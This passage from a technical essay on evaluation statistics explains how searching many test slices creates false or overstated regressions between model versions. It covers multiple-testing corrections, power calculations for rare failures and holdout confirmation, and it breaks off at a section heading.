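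The label should also fit items that weren't used to write it. Zeng and colleagues sorted new questions into their existing tree by comparing embeddings, without looking at any results. Models generally did badly on the new questions that fell into weak branches, including questions from a different benchmark. To check a suspected regression, the developer can have two labellers apply the written description to new prompts without seeing either model's answers, then calculate the score difference between the two models on each labeller's slice. If the drop appears in one slice but not the other, the description needs rewriting.

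## How searching produces false regressions

Even when two labellers agree completely on which questions belong in a slice, the new model may score lower on those questions by chance. The test items are a small sample of the questions that customers could ask, and some samples make the new model look worse than it is. An algorithm that scores thousands of slices will find many such samples and put them at the top of its list. It can also leave out slices where the new model really is worse.

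### Taking the worst of many

Suppose the new model is truly better at everything. Each item has a 6% chance of a negative flip and a 9% chance of a positive one, whatever its subject, language or length. These are the overall rates in the customer-assistant test. The expected score difference is then +3 points in every slice, so there is no regression to find. For a slice of 100 items, the standard error of the score difference is:

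√((0.06 + 0.09 − 0.03²) / 100) = 0.039, or 3.9 points

One slice of this size has about a 2.5% chance of appearing to lose five points or more. Among 2,000 independent slices, about 50 will appear to lose that much, and the worst will typically appear to lose ten points. The table gives the same calculation for other slice sizes.

| Items per slice | Standard error, in points | Slices out of 2,000 that appear to lose at least five points | Typical apparent loss in the worst slice, in points |
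|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.5 | 140 | 16 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 50 | 10 |
| 200 | 2.7 | 4 | 6 |
| 400 | 1.9 | Almost none | 3.5 |

A search would therefore find a ten-point loss on 100 items even if the new model had not regressed. The score on the legal questions in Portuguese also fell by ten points, but across 400 items, and the number of slices searched can't explain a loss that large on that many items.

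Testing each slice separately doesn't solve the problem. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires a loss of at least 1.64 standard errors, or 6.4 points on 100 items, and about 13 of the 2,000 slices would show a loss that large. If the update had made no difference anywhere, nearly 100 would. Chung and colleagues calculate that even eight tests at this level have a 34% chance of producing at least one false positive.

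### How overlap changes the numbers

A test of 10,000 items can contain only 100 non-overlapping slices of 100 items each, so 2,000 slices can't be fully independent. Two slices defined by unrelated attributes share about one item on average, which makes little difference, but many descriptions pick out almost the same items.

Suppose the 2,000 slices consist of 200 groups of ten near-copies. The expected number of apparent five-point losses is still about 50, but they come from about five groups, and that number varies more from one test to the next. The worst slice typically appears to have lost seven or eight points instead of ten. A developer could easily mistake the losses in ten near-copies for independent evidence, when they all come from the same unlucky set of items.

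A long list of results does not show that the results are sound. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2017) describes a standard search for rules in a data set called Covtype. In each of the top 197 million rules, the predicted outcome was less likely than usual when the condition held. This error came from the search criterion, not from chance.

Real slices also differ from random sets of items. In *Expect the Unexpected*, van Leeuwen and Ukkonen compared slices defined by up to three conditions with random subsets of the same sizes. In the Adult census data, about 1% of the slices had a target average at least 0.2 standard deviations above the overall average. For random subsets, the chance was about 1 in 10³². These deviations may be real, since people with the same occupation or marital status often have similar incomes. But they make comparison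 with a random set a very weak test for regressions. A slice that gained one point while everything else gained three could pass it without being a regression.

Flips are also more common on some kinds of question than on others. If 40% of a slice's items flip, half in each direction, the standard error of the score change is 6.3 points on 100 items. Slices with many flips will appear near the top of the list more often than stable ones, even if their expected score hasn't changed.

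### Why the reported loss is usually too large

A real regression also tends to look worse than it is, because the search is more likely to pick out slices where bad luck added to the loss. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the size of this effect, known as the *winner's curse*, on public leaderboards. The top score on SWE-bench Verified, 79.2% on 500 programming tasks, was an estimated 0.9 points too high because it was the highest of 173 scores. In 2025 the top score rose 13 times, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

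To check the effect directly, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. At the top rank, the error in the score averaged 2.4 points. The bias comes from sampling noise, so adding items reduces it but keeping the test secret does not. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items. In the table above, the worst slice's score difference is 13 points too low with 100 items and 6.5 points too low with 400.

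*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for a system that tries several changes to itself and keeps the one that scores best. It also works for the slice that scores worst:

expected overstatement = (1 − *h*²) × *σ* × *κ*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the measured score differences across slices, and *h*² is the share of their variance that reflects true differences. The factor *κ* is the expected distance of the most extreme slice from the average, in standard deviations. It is about 3.4 for 2,000 slices if the differences are normally distributed.

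Suppose the true score differences have a mean of +3 points and a standard deviation of 2, so that some slices did get worse. With 100 items per slice, *σ* is 4.3 points and *h*² is 0.21. The worst slice appears to have lost about 12 points, but its expected true loss is only 0.2. With 400 items per slice, the worst slice appears to have lost 6.5 points, and its expected true loss is 1.9.

A reporting threshold causes the same bias even with a single slice. If a slice of 100 items truly lost five points, a test at the 5% level will report it only when the measured loss is at least 6.4 points. That happens about a third of the time, and the average reported loss in those cases is about nine points.

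In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) compared one language model's error rates on questions with and without certain properties, such as needing several lookups across tables. They found six notable gaps in one half of the data and measured them again in the other half. The three largest shrank, from 67, 55 and 44 points to 48, 42 and 34, while the three smallest grew. Selection produces this pattern, but five of the six gaps involved the same underlying difficulty, so they are closer to two observations than six.

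### Choosing slices by the old model's success

A developer who wants to protect the old model's strengths may search only slices on which it scored well. This can create an apparent loss even with few candidates. In the customer-assistant test, the new model correctly answers 91.4% of the questions that the old model got right and 30% of those it got wrong. This example assumes that these rates hold everywhere and that the old model's accuracy varies between slices only by luck.

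| Old model's accuracy on the slice | New model's expected accuracy | Apparent score difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66.9% | +6.9 |
| 70% | 73.0% | +3.0 |
| 80% | 79.1% | −0.9 |
| 90% | 85.3% | −4.7 |

The true difference is +3 points in every row. Part of the old model's success on the last two slices was luck that the new model doesn't share, so the new model's score falls back towards the average. The bias is smaller if the old model did well because the questions were easy, since easy questions are usually easy for the new model too.

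Cacioli's Llama comparison shows this pattern. Of 187 items that the old version answered correctly at least 80% of the time, 105 reliably deteriorated and none improved. Of 454 that it answered correctly at most 20% of the time, 163 improved and none deteriorated. Cacioli argues that regression to the mean can't explain why Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law, because it should affect the same subjects in both families. This argument holds only if high-scoring items were spread across subjects in the same way for both old models. If Llama 3 had more of them in physics and Qwen 2.5 had more in law, regression to the mean could produce different losses.

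The bias is reversed if a company builds its test set from complaints about the old model. The new model will look better than it is, and the test may hide regressions. A developer can avoid both problems by choosing slices based on the old model's results on other items.

### When related items count as independent

The standard errors so far assume that each item provides separate evidence. But a slice of 100 legal questions may contain five questions about each of 20 contracts. If the new model misreads one contract, it may get all five wrong. The *design effect* measures how much this increases the variance:

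design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

Here *m* is the number of items in each cluster, and ICC is the intra-cluster correlation, which measures how similar the score differences are within a cluster. With five questions per contract and an ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2. The 100 questions then give only as much information as about 45 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 3.9 to 5.7 points. Nearly 200 of the 2,000 slices would appear to lose at least five points, instead of about 50.

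Miller found that clustering can matter even more. In DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error of a model's average score was 3.05 times the one that treated questions as independent. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in several languages, and 1.10 for the reading test RACE-H. For two models, he applies the correction to the score differences:

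standard error = (1 / *n*) × √(sum over clusters of (sum of (*d*ᵢ − *d*) within the cluster)²)

Here *dᵢ* is the score difference on one item, *d* is the average difference, and *n* is the number of items. Errors with the same sign within a cluster add up before squaring, which raises the result.

The developer has to choose clusters that suit the question. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) clustered the MMLU-Pro benchmark by its 14 subjects. For one pair of models, this raised the number of items needed to establish which was better from 432 to 13,621, because the gap between them came mainly from particular subjects. Differences between subjects add uncertainty to an overall ranking, but they are what a slice search is meant to find. For a slice search, the developer therefore has to correct for clusters inside the slice, such as passages, templates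 and translations.

### Using the same test set for many releases

A company that searches 2,000 slices at each of 12 releases can expect about 600 false five-point losses under the assumptions above. Reusing the same test items causes a further problem if the results influence the next version. Suppose developers choose between ten candidates by their scores on a weak slice. Some of the winner's advantage will be luck on those particular items. When that version becomes the old model, its replacement won't have the same luck and may appear to have got worse.

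Studies of ordinary benchmark reuse are fairly reassuring. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes work in which researchers collected new test data for established benchmarks. Accuracy was lower on the new data, but improvements on the old data largely carried over. One reason, according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), is that models trained on the same benchmark often make very similar predictions, which leaves developers less noise to exploit.

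That evidence mostly concerns a single overall score. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, argue that reusing a benchmark is riskier when developers see many scores. They built thousands of systems that sent each question to one of two language models at random. They used feedback on a fixed set of items to find promising systems, which they combined by majority vote. They then checked whether the combined system beat the real models on those items but not on held-out ones.

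| Feedback | Average share of trials with a false winner, over four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| New record overall scores only | 48.5% |
| Scores on each task, for systems that no earlier one had beaten across the board | 95.2% |

A report on thousands of slices gives developers even more detail. But this was a deliberate attack that used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions per benchmark, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal development has the same effect. A dozen releases are unlikely to do comparable damage, but an automated process that tests thousands of intermediate versions against the same slices could.

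### Choices that nobody recorded

A developer may make more comparisons than there are slices in the final search. Suppose the developer tries every combination of three ways of dividing prompts by length, two graders, two size exponents and two rules for scoring refusals, which makes 24 versions of the search. If the versions were independent, the developer would in effect be searching 48,000 slices, and the worst slice would typically appear to have lost 13 points instead of ten. In practice the versions share most of their data, so the increase is smaller.

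This doesn't require an intention to mislead. A developer who finds nothing with one length boundary may reasonably try another, then report only the search that found something. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) notes that such choices are numerous, including the prompt, sampling settings, number of retries and metric, and that many have no principled default.

Some choices are easy to overlook. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) audited its own ranking of eight model variants and found four further results that depended on undocumented decisions. These included how long to wait before classifying a slow model as unavailable, and which result to use for prompts measured in more than one round. Either decision could change a headline result without any change in the models' answers.

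### Real regressions that the search misses

Hämäläinen and Webb observe that missed discoveries are harder to detect than false ones. A developer can retest a slice on the list but has nothing to prompt a check of one that was left off. A slice of 100 items that truly lost five points would be expected to rank around fiftieth in the earlier list of 2,000, behind slices that had actually improved.

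A power calculation gives the number of items needed to detect a loss reliably. Kotawala uses a standard formula for paired comparisons:

*n* = (*z*_α + *z*_β)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

Here *δ* is the true loss and *σ*² is the variance of one item's score difference, which is the share of items that flip minus *δ*². The value *z*_α depends on how strict the test is, and *z*_β on the desired *power*, which is the probability of detecting the loss. For 80% power, *z*_β is 0.84. With a one-sided 5% test, *z*_α is 1.64. If 15% of items flip, detecting a five-point loss takes:

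*n* = (1.64 + 0.84)² × 0.1475 / 0.05² ≈ 365 items

This applies to one slice that the developer named in advance. The Bonferroni correction, a simple way to allow for many tests, divides the 5% level by the number of slices. For 1,000 slices, *z*_α rises to 3.89 and the number of items required rises to about 1,320.

| True loss, in points | One slice named in advance | 1,000 slices | 100,000 slices |
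|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,310 | 8,380 | 12,290 |
| 5 | 365 | 1,320 | 1,940 |
| 10 | 87 | 314 | 460 |

These counts are for items in the slice. If legal questions in Portuguese make up 4% of the test, the test needs about 33,000 items to contain 1,320 of them. With the 400 available, a search of 1,000 slices would detect a true five-point loss only 10% of the time. It would detect a true ten-point loss about 93% of the time, or about three quarters of the time if 20% of the slice's items flip, as they do in the worked example.

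The number of items needed to detect a five-point loss grows more slowly as the search covers more slices. Going from one slice to 1,000 makes that number 3.6 times as large, but going from 1,000 to 100,000 increases it by less than 50%. Halving the loss that the developer wants to detect has a larger effect than either change, roughly quadrupling the number of items.

Small evaluations can easily miss large changes. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) compared two systems on 60 tasks, which gave it only a 7.9% chance of detecting a true improvement on 5% of tasks. It would have needed 157 tasks to detect one reliably. That is fewer than 365 because the calculation assumes that no task gets worse. Repantis and colleagues simulated their own procedure, which compares a slice with the remaining items and then checks the result on held-out data. With 115 to 160 items in total, it confirmed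 gaps of 5 to 15 points between 0.4% and 9.7% of the time. Only gaps of at least 36 points were confirmed 80% of the time.

A planning mistake can also make a test too small. Kotawala warns that several common calculators give the sample size for each of two separate groups. Reducing that figure to account for the correlation between models yields about half the items a paired test needs. In one example, this gave 515 items instead of 1,028. A search that finds nothing is informative only if the slices were large enough, so developers should report the smallest loss they could reliably have detected.

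### Rare but serious failures

The problem is worse for failures that are rare but dangerous, such as advising someone with signs of a stroke to wait until morning. If the new model does this on 1 in 1,000 questions of a certain kind, a slice of 365 such questions has a 69% chance of containing no failures, and giving failures a high severity weight then makes no difference. A million such questions from customers would produce about 1,000 failures.

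Detecting an increase in a rare failure takes even more data. Suppose the rate doubles from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and the two models fail on different items. With the same 5% test and 80% power, the developer would need about 185,000 items in that slice alone.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates what a test without any failures can establish about one model. 138 clean results halve the odds that the failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5%, and 458 cut those odds to a tenth. When the choice is between a rate of 1 in 100,000 and half that, even 100,000 clean results would not halve the odds. Ordinary test sets can therefore give useful evidence about common failures but very little about the rarest ones.

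Searching for a failure directly can be more efficient than adding ordinary questions. In Kaur's example, one attempt to provoke a failure succeeds 90% of the time if a model is unsafe and 10% if it is safe. If the attempt does not succeed, that result is as informative as about 4,400 prompts that produce no failure in a test for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. But the attempt must distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. A prompt that makes both the old and the new model fail every time reveals a danger but not a regression.

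Developers can also estimate how likely each prompt is to cause a failure, without waiting for a failure to occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that the highest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of prompts, and used this pattern to forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as were tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a deliberately unsafe version of a model to estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, but this requires access to the model's weights.

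A single serious failure may justify holding back a release, even though it can't show that the new model is worse than the old one. To check, the developer can run both models many times on the prompt that produced the failure and on close variants of it. If the old model fails just as often, the developer has found a danger that its customers already face.

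## Separating real regressions from chance

Once a search has produced candidate slices, the developer can use statistical tests to decide which show real regressions. A test assumes a *null hypothesis*, under which there is nothing to report, and computes a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A small p-value is evidence only against that null hypothesis, so the choice of null hypothesis determines what the test can show.

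### Choosing the null hypothesis

Pattern miners often shuffle the outcomes across items. In the customer-assistant test, this means keeping every item's description unchanged, randomly reassigning the 10,000 score differences among the items, and recalculating the slice's average. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which that average is at least as low as the real one. The null hypothesis is that the slice is no different from a random set of the same number of items. *SubROC*'s final filter tests nearly the same hypothesis.

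Like a quality measure based on the average, this test can flag a small gain as a regression and miss a loss shared by every slice. For example, the delivery questions gained 0.2 points, but fewer than one shuffle in 5,000 would give them a gain that small, so the test would flag them.

The developer can instead swap the two models' labels within each item with probability one half. Each swap reverses the sign of that item's score difference. The null hypothesis is now that the labels are interchangeable within each item. Rejecting it shows that something changed, but a two-sided test rejects it as readily for a slice that gained ten points as for one that lost ten.

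For a regression, the null hypothesis must be that the slice's expected score difference is zero or higher, and the test must be one-sided, so that only a low score counts against the null. The table compares the three tests at the 5% level, without correcting for the search.

| Slice | Negative flips | Positive flips | Different from the rest? | Changed? | Worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal questions in Portuguese | 60 | 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
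| Delivery questions | 100 | 104 | Yes | No evidence | No evidence |
| 400 questions that gained ten points | 20 | 60 | Yes | Yes | No evidence |

### The sign test on flips

With right-or-wrong grading, the developer can calculate the result of swapping labels exactly. Swapping has no effect on items where both models were right or both were wrong. If the models are equally accurate on the slice, each remaining item is as likely to be a negative flip as a positive one, like a fair coin. For a slice with *n* flips, of which *b* are negative, the one-sided p-value is:

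*p* = [C(*n*, *b*) + C(*n*, *b* + 1) + … + C(*n*, *n*)] / 2ⁿ

C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *n*. This *sign test* is the exact, one-sided form of McNemar's test. When there are many flips, a good approximation is:

*z* = (negative flips − positive flips) / √(negative flips + positive flips)

For the legal questions in Portuguese, *z* is 40 / √80, or 4.5, and the exact p-value is 0.0000043. A tiny slice can provide only weak evidence, since four negative flips and no positive ones give a p-value of 6%, and five give 3%.

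The sign test assumes that flips are independent. If the slice contains several questions about each contract, the developer should toss one coin per contract and swap the two versions' results on all its questions together. Swapping also works for ratings, but with few items it can mislead if the score differences are very lopsided, such as many small gains and a few large losses.

### Correcting for every slice searched

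A p-value of 0.0000043 would be conclusive for a slice chosen in advance, but it is weaker evidence for a slice found by searching. A search over 20 attributes with five values each and up to three conditions covers 147,350 slices. If nothing had changed anywhere, the expected number of slices with a p-value this low could be as high as 0.63.

Procedures that correct for testing many slices control one of two error rates. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of reporting at least one false discovery, and the *false discovery rate* is the expected share of reported slices that are false discoveries.

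| Procedure | What it controls | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, Holm | Family-wise error rate | None about how slices overlap |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | False discovery rate | Tests are independent or positively related in a particular way |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | False discovery rate | None about how slices overlap |
| Westfall–Young | Family-wise error rate | The shuffling matches the null hypothesis |
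| Holdout | Either, depending on the correction applied | Nobody used the confirmation items to choose slices |
| Alpha-investing | Expected false discoveries divided by expected discoveries | Each p-value is valid given the earlier results |
| Distribution of false discoveries | Approximately the family-wise error rate | The best scores from shuffled data follow a normal curve |

The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05 / 147,350, or about 0.00000034, so the legal questions in Portuguese fail. Of their 80 flips, 60 were negative, and at least 63 would have to be negative to pass.

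Holm's procedure is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / *m*, where *m* is the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 / (*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. This makes almost no difference to a search over 147,350 slices, but it can help when there are only ten tests.

In *Discovering Significant Patterns*, Webb (2007) generated 100 data sets, each with 100 unrelated yes-or-no variables, so every pattern was false. A search using an uncorrected 5% significance test still filled its list of 1,000 patterns every time. It found none after a Bonferroni correction for all 12.3 billion possible patterns.

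Some patterns can pass even after the correction. In records of 88,162 supermarket baskets, 5,088 patterns passed a threshold of about 10⁻²¹. Those associations must have been very strong, whereas a ten-point drop on 400 questions is modest.

Searching fewer slices makes the correction milder. Limiting each slice to two conditions leaves 4,850 slices, and the legal questions in Portuguese then pass with a corrected p-value of 0.02. The developer has to set this limit before seeing the results, and the search can't find any regression that needs three conditions to describe.

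Some slices can also be left out of the count because they could never pass. *Efficient Discovery of Significant Patterns with Few-Shot Resampling* (Pellegrina and Vandin, 2024) describes LAMP, a method that leaves out such patterns. This also works for the sign test, because the number of flips in a slice limits how small its p-value can be but doesn't reveal their direction. If flips are spread evenly, a slice with three conditions has about 12 of them, and even if all 12 were negative, the p-value would be 0.0002, which is too high to pass. Leaving out these slices would reduce the correction from 147,350 to about 13,000. The legal questions in Portuguese would then need 61 negative flips, so they would still narrowly fail.

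A correction for the number of slices doesn't remove unnecessary conditions. If answers to legal questions in Portuguese really got worse, the slice of those questions that customers sent on a weekday can pass too. Webb therefore also tests whether each condition contributes. A developer could require answers to the weekday questions to have worsened significantly more than answers to the weekend ones. These extra tests need no further correction, because requiring a slice to pass more tests can only reduce the number of false discoveries.

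### Controlling the share of false discoveries

The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest. It finds the largest rank *k* at which the p-value is at most *k* × 0.05 / *m*, then reports the first *k* slices. The threshold therefore loosens as more slices have small p-values. The legal questions in Portuguese would pass if at least 13 of the 147,350 slices had p-values no higher than theirs.

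The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or have a particular kind of positive dependence. The *Benjamini–Yekutieli* version allows any dependence, but divides the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*. This sum is 2.9 for ten tests and about 12.5 for 147,350 slices, so the legal questions would need to be among 158 slices with p-values that low.

Near-copies make the false discovery rate hard to interpret. Suppose the procedure reports 18 versions of one real regression and two unrelated false discoveries. Only 10% of the reported slices are false, but after the copies are merged, two of the three findings are false. The copies also raise *k*, which makes it easier for unrelated slices to pass. Using separate data to remove near-copies before testing avoids both problems.

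### Repeating the search on shuffled data

The *Westfall–Young* method directly measures the effect of searching. The developer shuffles the data so that the null hypothesis is true, repeats the entire search, and records the smallest p-value in any slice. After 1,000 repetitions, the 50th-lowest of these p-values becomes the threshold, because only about 5% of searches through shuffled data find anything lower. Slices that overlap in the real data also overlap in the shuffled data, so the threshold accounts for the overlap and the method can detect more than Bonferroni.

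In a search for regressions, the developer should toss a coin for each item to decide whether to swap the two models' labels, and apply the result in every slice that contains the item. Each slice then keeps its number of flips, so slices with many flips get no unfair advantage.

Recording p-values also works better than recording the net number of lost answers, because p-values put slices of different sizes on a common scale. Each of the 100 slices with one condition has 2,000 items and about 300 flips. In 5% of searches through swapped data, at least one of these slices would show a net loss of about 57 answers or more. The legal questions in Portuguese had a net loss of only 40, so they would miss that threshold because of random variation in slices five times their size.

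Duivesteijn and Arno Knobbe developed a related method, the *distribution of false discoveries*. They shuffle the target column, run the search, and keep the quality of the best slice, which must be a false discovery. After many repetitions, they fit a normal curve to these qualities and use it to calculate a p-value for each slice in the real results. The curve also gives the minimum quality a slice needs to be significant. In a data set of 24 contact-lens patients, the minimum at the 5% level was a weighted relative accuracy of 0.068, and the best slice in the unshuffled data had 0.188.

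Duivesteijn tested up to 1,000 of the best slices for each outcome in 20 data sets. At the 5% significance level, every slice passed in five data sets, including the census data, but only 39% passed in a data set of 306 surgery patients and 7% in the contact-lens data.

The normal curve probably makes extreme results look too significant. Duivesteijn justifies it with the central limit theorem, but that theorem applies to the average of many best scores, and each slice's quality is compared with the distribution of individual best scores. The largest of many values usually has a long upper tail. If the best scores follow the Gumbel distribution, a common model for largest values, the probability of a score at least three standard deviations above their mean is about 1.2%, compared with 0.13% under the normal curve. Counting how many shuffled searches produced a better slice avoids this error,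 although it can't rank slices that scored higher than every shuffled result.

Repeating a slow search thousands of times may be impractical. Pellegrina and Vandin's algorithm, FSR, needs only a few shuffled data sets because it combines them with a mathematical bound on how far any pattern could deviate by chance. It controls the family-wise error rate. In their experiments, it was the only method that finished in a reasonable time on the hardest data sets.

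But FSR tests whether a pattern differs from the rest of the data. If a developer gave it the 1,500 flips with "negative" as the target, it could wrongly report the delivery questions as a regression, because 49% of their flips are negative, compared with 40% overall. A version for regressions would have to compare each slice's share of negative flips with 50%, and the proofs would have to cover that comparison.

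### Keeping items for confirmation

In the *holdout* method, the developer randomly splits the items into a *discovery set* and a *confirmation set*. The search uses only the discovery set, and the developer tests the slices it selects on the confirmation set. The correction for multiple testing then has to account only for the selected slices, rather than every slice searched, because the confirmation set didn't influence the selection. Related items, such as questions about the same contract, have to go into the same set.

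Suppose the developer divides the 10,000 questions in half and tests the ten best slices, including the legal questions in Portuguese, on the confirmation half. If the flips divide evenly, that half has 200 of these legal questions, with 30 negative and 10 positive flips. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.0011, which is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.005 for ten tests, so the slice passes.

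| Test | Flips | P-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items, 147,350 slices | 60 against 20 | 0.0000043 | 0.00000034 | Fails |
| All items, 4,850 slices | 60 against 20 | 0.0000043 | 0.000010 | Passes |
| Confirmation half, 10 candidates | 30 against 10 | 0.0011 | 0.005 | Passes |
| Confirmation half, 100 candidates | 30 against 10 | 0.0011 | 0.0005 | Fails |

Splitting the sample still makes a real regression easier to miss, because real samples rarely divide so neatly. If the slice's true rates are 15% negative and 5% positive flips, it has about a 70% chance of passing as one of ten candidates with 200 confirmation questions, and about a 97% chance with 400 fresh ones. For a true five-point loss, with 10% negative and 5% positive flips, going from 400 questions to 200 reduces the chance from a little under half to less than a fifth.

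These figures assume that the slice is among the ten candidates. The search also uses only half the data, which raises the standard error of the slice's score difference from 2.2 to 3.1 points and makes chance findings more likely to displace it from the list. The alternative, testing all 147,350 slices on the full data, would still detect the ten-point loss only a little over a quarter of the time.

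Webb compared the two approaches on ten real data sets. The holdout method found the most patterns in seven, and a Bonferroni correction for the whole search found the most in three. The holdout method had the greater advantage when the search covered more patterns.

In another experiment, Webb planted 40 true patterns in artificial data. With 16,000 records and up to four conditions, the holdout method confirmed about 22 of them when it tested the 100 strongest candidates, 32 with 1,000 and 35 with 10,000. Most of the patterns it missed had never become candidates. When Webb first removed any patterns that failed an uncorrected 5% test on the discovery set, 1,000 candidates were enough to confirm all 40. The uncorrected test is sound here because the final test uses other data.

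The search and confirmation sets don't have to be the same size. With 70% of the items in the confirmation set, the ten-point loss would have about an 88% chance of being confirmed if it were one of ten candidates, but the search would have only 120 of the 400 questions to find it with. Webb leaves open how best to divide the items.

The developer can use the confirmation set only once for a given list. If the developer changes a description after seeing its result, for example by moving a length limit, the confirmation items become discovery items, and the new description needs to be tested on new items.

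### Testing during the search

Slice Finder, the system for finding a single model's weak slices, tests them as it goes, using *alpha-investing*, which treats the permitted error rate as a budget. The search starts with a budget of, say, 0.05 and uses some of it on each test. Every significant result adds to the budget, so the developer doesn't need to know in advance how many tests there will be.

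Slice Finder first tests slices with few conditions and many items, and risks its whole budget on each test. This works well if the first slices are real problems. But if each test really does risk the whole budget, a single failure leaves nothing for later tests.

Chung and colleagues compared alpha-investing with Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg on census data, for error levels up to 0.01. They report that alpha-investing was slightly better than both at identifying the right slices. Their explanation of the chart showing error and detection rates is inconsistent. They call Bonferroni conservative but also say it has a high false discovery rate, although a conservative correction should produce few false discoveries. They also don't explain how they decided which slices were real problems. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that alpha-investing controls errors.

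A more serious difficulty is that Slice Finder measures each slice's effect size first and tests only those above a threshold, using the same data for both steps. If losses vary equally inside and outside a slice that is small compared with the rest, its test statistic is approximately:

*t* ≈ effect size × √(number of items in the slice)

With a threshold of 0.4, every slice of 25 items that passes the filter has a *t* of at least 2, and so a p-value below about 2.3%. Suppose the search covers 10,000 slices of this size and none contains a real regression. About 230 will pass the filter by chance, and all of them will then be significant at the 5% level. Alpha-investing can't prevent this because it is applied only to those 230 slices, where every test succeeds, and not to all 10,000 that were searched.

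The p-values are therefore invalid after the filter. Webb identifies the same mistake in an earlier system called STUCCO. He argues that the correction must count all the patterns the tested ones were selected from, because choosing those most likely to pass doesn't reduce the risk of finding them by chance.

Chung and colleagues' credit-card example had 984 transactions and 29 attributes. One reported slice contained 28 transactions and had an effect size of 0.54, or about 2.8 standard errors. If each attribute were split into five ranges, there would be 10,150 slices with two conditions, and about 26 of them could look that bad by chance. In this part of their paper, the researchers assumed that all the reported slices were significant.

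A developer can keep the effect-size filter by applying it to the discovery set and running the significance tests on the confirmation set. In a model comparison, the test also has to compare the slice's change between versions with zero, instead of with the change in the rest of the data.

### Bounds that hold for many slices at once

A significance test gives a yes or no, but a developer also needs to know how large a loss could be. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) shows how to calculate bounds for every slice that all hold simultaneously with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The developer can therefore pick any slice after seeing all the results and still rely on its bound.

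They use the *bootstrap*, which imitates new samples by drawing items from the existing data with replacement:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size as the original.
2. In every slice, measure how far the new average is from the original one, and scale this distance to account for the slice's size.
3. Record the largest scaled distance in any slice.
4. Repeat many times and take the value that 95% of these records do not exceed.
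5. Convert this value back into a margin for each slice.

The procedure can handle an infinite set of slices, such as all possible ranges of prompt length. In one example, Cherian and Candès checked a method whose prediction ranges were supposed to contain the correct answer 90% of the time (90% coverage). Using 4,000 data points, they could say with 95% confidence that coverage was at least 80.2% in every interval of a certain width, and at least 83.0% in every interval twice as wide.

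The guarantee is exact only for large samples. In simulations with 100 to 400 items, bounds intended to hold 90% of the time held 81% to 87%. Small slices also get very wide margins. Users can set a minimum share of the data, such as 1%, below which the margin grows much faster as the slice shrinks.

For a regression, the score difference replaces the performance measure, and the target is zero. Such bounds can give a minimum size for the loss, which a test alone does not. In a simple Bonferroni calculation using all the data and 147,350 slices, the upper bound on the score difference for legal questions in Portuguese is +0.8 points, so the true difference could be zero. With ten candidates and 200 confirmation questions each, the upper bound is −2.1 points, so the developer can report a measured loss of ten points and a confirmed loss of at least two.

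Lower bounds can also rule out large regressions, which a nonsignificant test result can't do. If the lower bound for every slice is above −5 points, the developer can say that no slice in the search lost more than five points.

Cherian and Candès also *flag* groups with poor results, using Benjamini–Hochberg to control the false discovery rate. They prove that this controls the rate in large samples with a known target if the groups don't overlap or the performance measure has only two values. Score differences have three values (−1, 0 and +1), so the proof doesn't cover overlapping slices in a model comparison. Cherian and Candès expect the procedure to work more widely, and in tests on income data the false discovery rate stayed well below the intended 10%, even when their assumptions didn't hold.

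They also flagged groups for which COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, performed poorly. When they looked at how often its high-risk predictions were correct, the flagged groups were women, women under 25, and white women under 25. Each group contains the next, so the three flags may reflect a single problem.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies a faster alternative, *empirical likelihood*, to the same task. This method gives every item equal weight, then finds the smallest change in the weights that would make the slice's average match the null hypothesis. The larger that change, the stronger the evidence against the hypothesis.

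In a simulation with ten groups and 4,000 items, Cherian and Candès's basic bootstrap took 50 minutes, empirical likelihood took 28 minutes, and a simplified version took about two seconds. Empirical likelihood was also more accurate than the bootstrap. Its 95% confidence regions contained the true values in 94% to 95% of trials in most settings, compared with 89% to 93% for the bootstrap.

These tests used at most ten groups, none of which overlapped. The method for bounding all groups together fails if two descriptions select exactly the same items, as often happens in slice searches. It therefore suits a short list of distinct candidates better than a full search.

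### Testing against a tolerance

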